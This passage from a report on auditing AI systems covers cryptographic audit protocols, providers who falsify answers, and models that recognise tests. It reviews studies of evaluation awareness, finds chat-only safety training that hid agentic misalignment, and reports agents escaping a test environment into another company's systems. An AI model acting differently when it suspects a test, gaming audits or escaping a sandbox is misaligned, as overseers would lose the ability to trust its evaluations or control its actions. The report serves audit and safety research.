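2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the results cryptographically, so that it can't alter them later.
3. The auditor reads a random selection of the results by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones.

The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size. The lookups are also fast, at about a tenth of a second each for a one-gigabyte database.

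The provider now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with a margin for the luck of the draw. Let *N* be the size of the smaller group among the candidates and *n* its size in the audit. To pass with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for the provider to change

(*g* + √(2 ln(4/δ)/*n*)) × *N*

answers, rounded up. With 2,000 candidates, the same 400 audited cases and a 95% chance of passing, that is 220 answers instead of two.

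This comparison makes the protocol look better than it is, because 220 changes are more than enough. The formula also applies here only if the auditor tolerates a gap of more than 21 points. By a normal approximation with approval rates near 50%, about 84 changes would give the same 95% chance of passing, and ten would give roughly an even chance.

The chance of detection depends on the share of answers the provider changes, not their number. Suppose the auditor knows the true answers to *k* of the cases, perhaps from the provider's public service, and each has a probability *q* of looking like any other case to the provider. If the provider changes a share *s* of all answers, the auditor catches at least one change with probability 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*k*. With *k* = 5 and *q* = 0.8, changing 2 of 400 answers gives a 2% chance of detection, as does changing 10 of 2,000, because the share is the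 same. Changing 84 of 2,000 gives about 16%. The increase to 16% therefore comes from the safety margin a cautious provider needs, and adding more candidates doesn't raise the chance further.

In simulations on three datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the probability of detection. But the probability stayed very low on a collection of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, even when the auditor knew 50 of the true answers.

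An auditor could run L* on such a database, since private retrieval lets each lookup depend on the previous result. For the approval agent, the provider would record the outcome of all 127 sequences with at most six messages, and the auditor would read 27 of them. This works only for very small alphabets, since 20 message types would produce 64 million sequences of exactly six messages. It also gives a strict rule little protection against falsified answers. The flawed agent and the intended policy differ on just five of the 127 sequences, and a provider who falsified those five would certainly pass unless the auditor already knew the true answer to one of them.

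### Can the auditor tell that an answer is false?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well auditors with different resources can spot false answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. The substituted input always had the opposite prediction but similar confidence, so the false answer looked plausible. They trained a detector on about 1,050 of the classifiers, then tested whether it could recognise false answers from classifiers it had not seen.

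Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50. With only the yes-or-no predictions, the detector stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, AUROC rose by 0.08 when the detector had access to the classifier's raw score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first. The middle layer added almost nothing. About 100 queries per classifier gave most of the benefit.

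An auditor can't tell from a prediction alone which input produced it. The first hidden layer is closest to the input and probably retains details that later layers discard. When the task was instead to estimate an honest provider's fairness gap, data and computing power mattered more than access, because the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

The detector didn't use the correct answers, so the result doesn't rule out the checks that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose. The experiment also assumes that the developer hands over the genuine internal activity behind the false answer. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one output, but they didn't test a developer who tried. A developer could also give the auditor a complete second model, whose genuine internals and answers would match each other perfectly.

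### When the model recognises a test

Even if an honest provider gives the auditor the same model as everyone else, the auditor may be unable to observe some of the model's behaviour. A language model's response, *f*(*x*, *c*), depends on the request *x* and the context *c*, which includes the wording, file names, tools and anything else the model can read. If everything the auditor sends looks like a test, the auditor learns only *f*(*x*, test). Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, allows *f*(*x*, real) to differ.

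Suppose the approval agent follows the intended policy in a folder of obviously invented files, but gives in at the third request in a folder that somebody has used for years. An auditor who works only with invented files will learn the intended policy. Any guarantee from random or conformance testing will hold only for invented folders.

An auditor who can produce both contexts faces an ordinary learning problem. The type of folder becomes an extra symbol at the start of each sequence, and eight states describe the agent: a starting state, three for the intended policy and four for the flawed one. But if every folder the auditor builds contains some sign of its origin, no number of queries will reach the four flawed states. Unlike a secret phrase, which is easy to type once guessed, a lived-in folder is hard to fake even for an auditor who can easily describe one.

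*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of this ability. It uses 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each of 12 models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether somebody needed the result for a real task. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. For each model, the researchers chose the questions that worked best on a fifth of the data, because a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 AUROC.

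The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus would therefore rank a random test above a random real conversation 89% of the time. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Some of this success may come from clues unrelated to testing. Differences in which model wrote the responses in the real conversations accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more realistic. Mixing transcripts from different model families can therefore change the ranking of the models. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family as the model under test. For mixed collections they offer a correction that rescales the scores, but the AUROC figures above are uncorrected. They also note that their real conversations came from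 public sources and may not resemble any provider's traffic.

An auditor could still expose a model that recognises most tests but not all. If the model failed to recognise one test in ten, independently each time, then 30 tests of a behaviour it shows in real use would have a 96% chance of exposing that behaviour at least once. However, the failures are unlikely to be independent. Thirty tests in the same invented folder share the same clues, so the auditor would do better to build a different folder for each test.

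### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

EvalDetectBench measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it acts on that knowledge. The possibility that a model might do so was enough to stop Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, from giving a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Apollo's statement in Anthropic's system card for the model, published in February 2026, Apollo had access to two early versions and found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model often said that it was being tested, and Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. It asked readers not to treat its tests as evidence either way.

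The UK's AI Security Institute examined an early version of the same model over three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. The table gives its results on evaluation awareness.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

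Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the older models but recognised them more reliably. An auditor who searched transcripts for remarks about being tested would have wrongly concluded that it recognised them less reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open models. In each model, the internal activity of at least one layer separated tests from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show it.

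The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. This correlation could arise because blatantly harmful requests both look like tests and deserve a refusal. The paper also cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who manipulated models' internal signal of being tested and changed how often the models complied with harmful requests.

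Anthropic tried a similar intervention on Opus 4.6. In an automated audit, suppressing one of four internal signals associated with testing led to moderately more misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout.

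Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may be less safe in real use than the tests suggest, or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. The near-zero results are less reassuring because suppression in the blackmail test only reduced the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported that a later model, Opus 4.8, improved on most alignment measures, but again noted some "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

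On the other side, Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect on reasoning models' behavior when the models say they are being tested. This doesn't settle whether models behave differently when they recognize a test without saying so.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared recognition and behaviour across 37 open models. Only 24 recognised tests better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, below a human score of 0.819 from an earlier study. Several models relied on formatting. When the researchers varied the format and purpose of prompts separately, the AUROC of one nine-billion-parameter model fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

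In a separate experiment, 35 of the models received harmful requests with different framings. On average, they complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told the situation was real. If these models simply behaved better under observation, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance for a few models, by as much as 30 percentage points. Across the study, only one of 15 correlations between the measures of recognition, behaviour and control was significant.

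An auditor can't infer from these results how a new system will behave. Many recent frontier models recognise tests, but the effect of this ranges from negligible to large, depending on the model and the behaviour. The auditor has to measure the effect on the system under audit, for example by sending the same requests in two contexts that differ only in how closely they resemble a test. Detecting a fall in compliance from 18% to 12% with 80% probability takes about 550 conversations in each context. Even then, the comparison can't show what would happen in a context more realistic than any the auditor can build.

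### Training on the audit's questions

A model can also do unusually well in an audit because it was trained on similar questions. Suppose a developer trains the approval agent on many conversations like the ones auditors send, with an invented folder and three blunt requests, and the agent learns to refuse in them. Training rewards only the responses in those conversations, and a model flexible enough to fit almost any set of answers can learn them without changing what it does elsewhere. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive the auditor and the model has no concept of an audit.

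Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which this happened. A model that had learned to cheat on its coding tasks in training became misaligned on six evaluations. The researchers then gave it further safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it looked aligned in chat tests, so an audit that used only chat questions would have passed it, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent.

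Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping their questions private and replacing any they have disclosed. Rewording old questions may not be enough, because the chat training improved answers to chat questions generally. At least some private tests should therefore use a different setting, such as one where the model acts as an agent with real tools.

### What can the auditor do?

Making tests more realistic by removing clues from the wording has limited effect. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models why they took a prompt for a test. For models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details accounted for over 90% of the reasons. For models with around 12 billion or more, that share fell to about 60%, and recognising a known benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose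 accounted for about 35%. On 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests, editing the text changed the verdict in 48% of cases, and combining the edits with an intervention on the model's internals changed it in 70.5%. These figures describe how the models classified the prompts, not how they behaved. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so editing may work even less well on frontier models.

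An auditor can at least check how realistic the tests are by mixing test transcripts with real ones before the main audit and asking the model to tell them apart, as the AI Security Institute did. If the model picks out the test 80% of the time, the tests still contain usable clues. A result near 50% is weaker evidence because the model may not answer honestly. Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether models do.

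Sending unannounced queries through ordinary customer accounts makes it harder for a provider to single out the auditor. Private retrieval does the same for a set of questions the provider has agreed to answer. Neither method does much about evaluation awareness, because the model may still recognize a test from the content of the conversation.

Data from real use addresses both problems. Li and colleagues describe a technique proposed by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, in which evaluators take a real conversation, remove the last response and have the new model write another. This gives the auditor the model's answer in a context that a real user created. Some clues remain, however. Even after the judging model had rewritten the last nine messages, the identity of the original model still accounted for a substantial share of the variation in scores. The auditor can also use only histories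 that have actually occurred. If no user has ever sent three unapproved requests in a row, the technique can't produce the answer to *rrr*. For an agent, somebody must also reconstruct the files and tools as they were at the time.

Internal evidence can reveal differences in a model that don't show in its answers. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, the reasoning model's internal readings shifted steadily, but its answers hardly changed until the share of harmful advice reached 90%. Kaplan also cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it would with real users. However, they already knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model.

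Detectors trained on one kind of deception may also fail on another. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on four language models, detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and averaged 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data tended to make performance on new kinds slightly worse.

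Developers often restrict such access anyway. Goyal and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days on the only outside investigation, and they could not query the main model involved.

If a provider might substitute a different model, the auditor also needs proof that the audited model is the one in use. Godinot and colleagues' paper on oblivious audits mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. One such method certifies fairness on the data the deployed system receives. These proofs need the provider's cooperation and can require a lot of computing power.

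For an agent like the one in the approval example, an auditor may be able to use real context in the queries. With a customer's consent, the auditor could copy the customer's folder and message history and send the test messages through the customer's account. The provider would see an ordinary customer, and the model's input would include files that a person had created for real work. Three requests in a row would be enough to expose the flaw, and the auditor could discard the copy afterwards.
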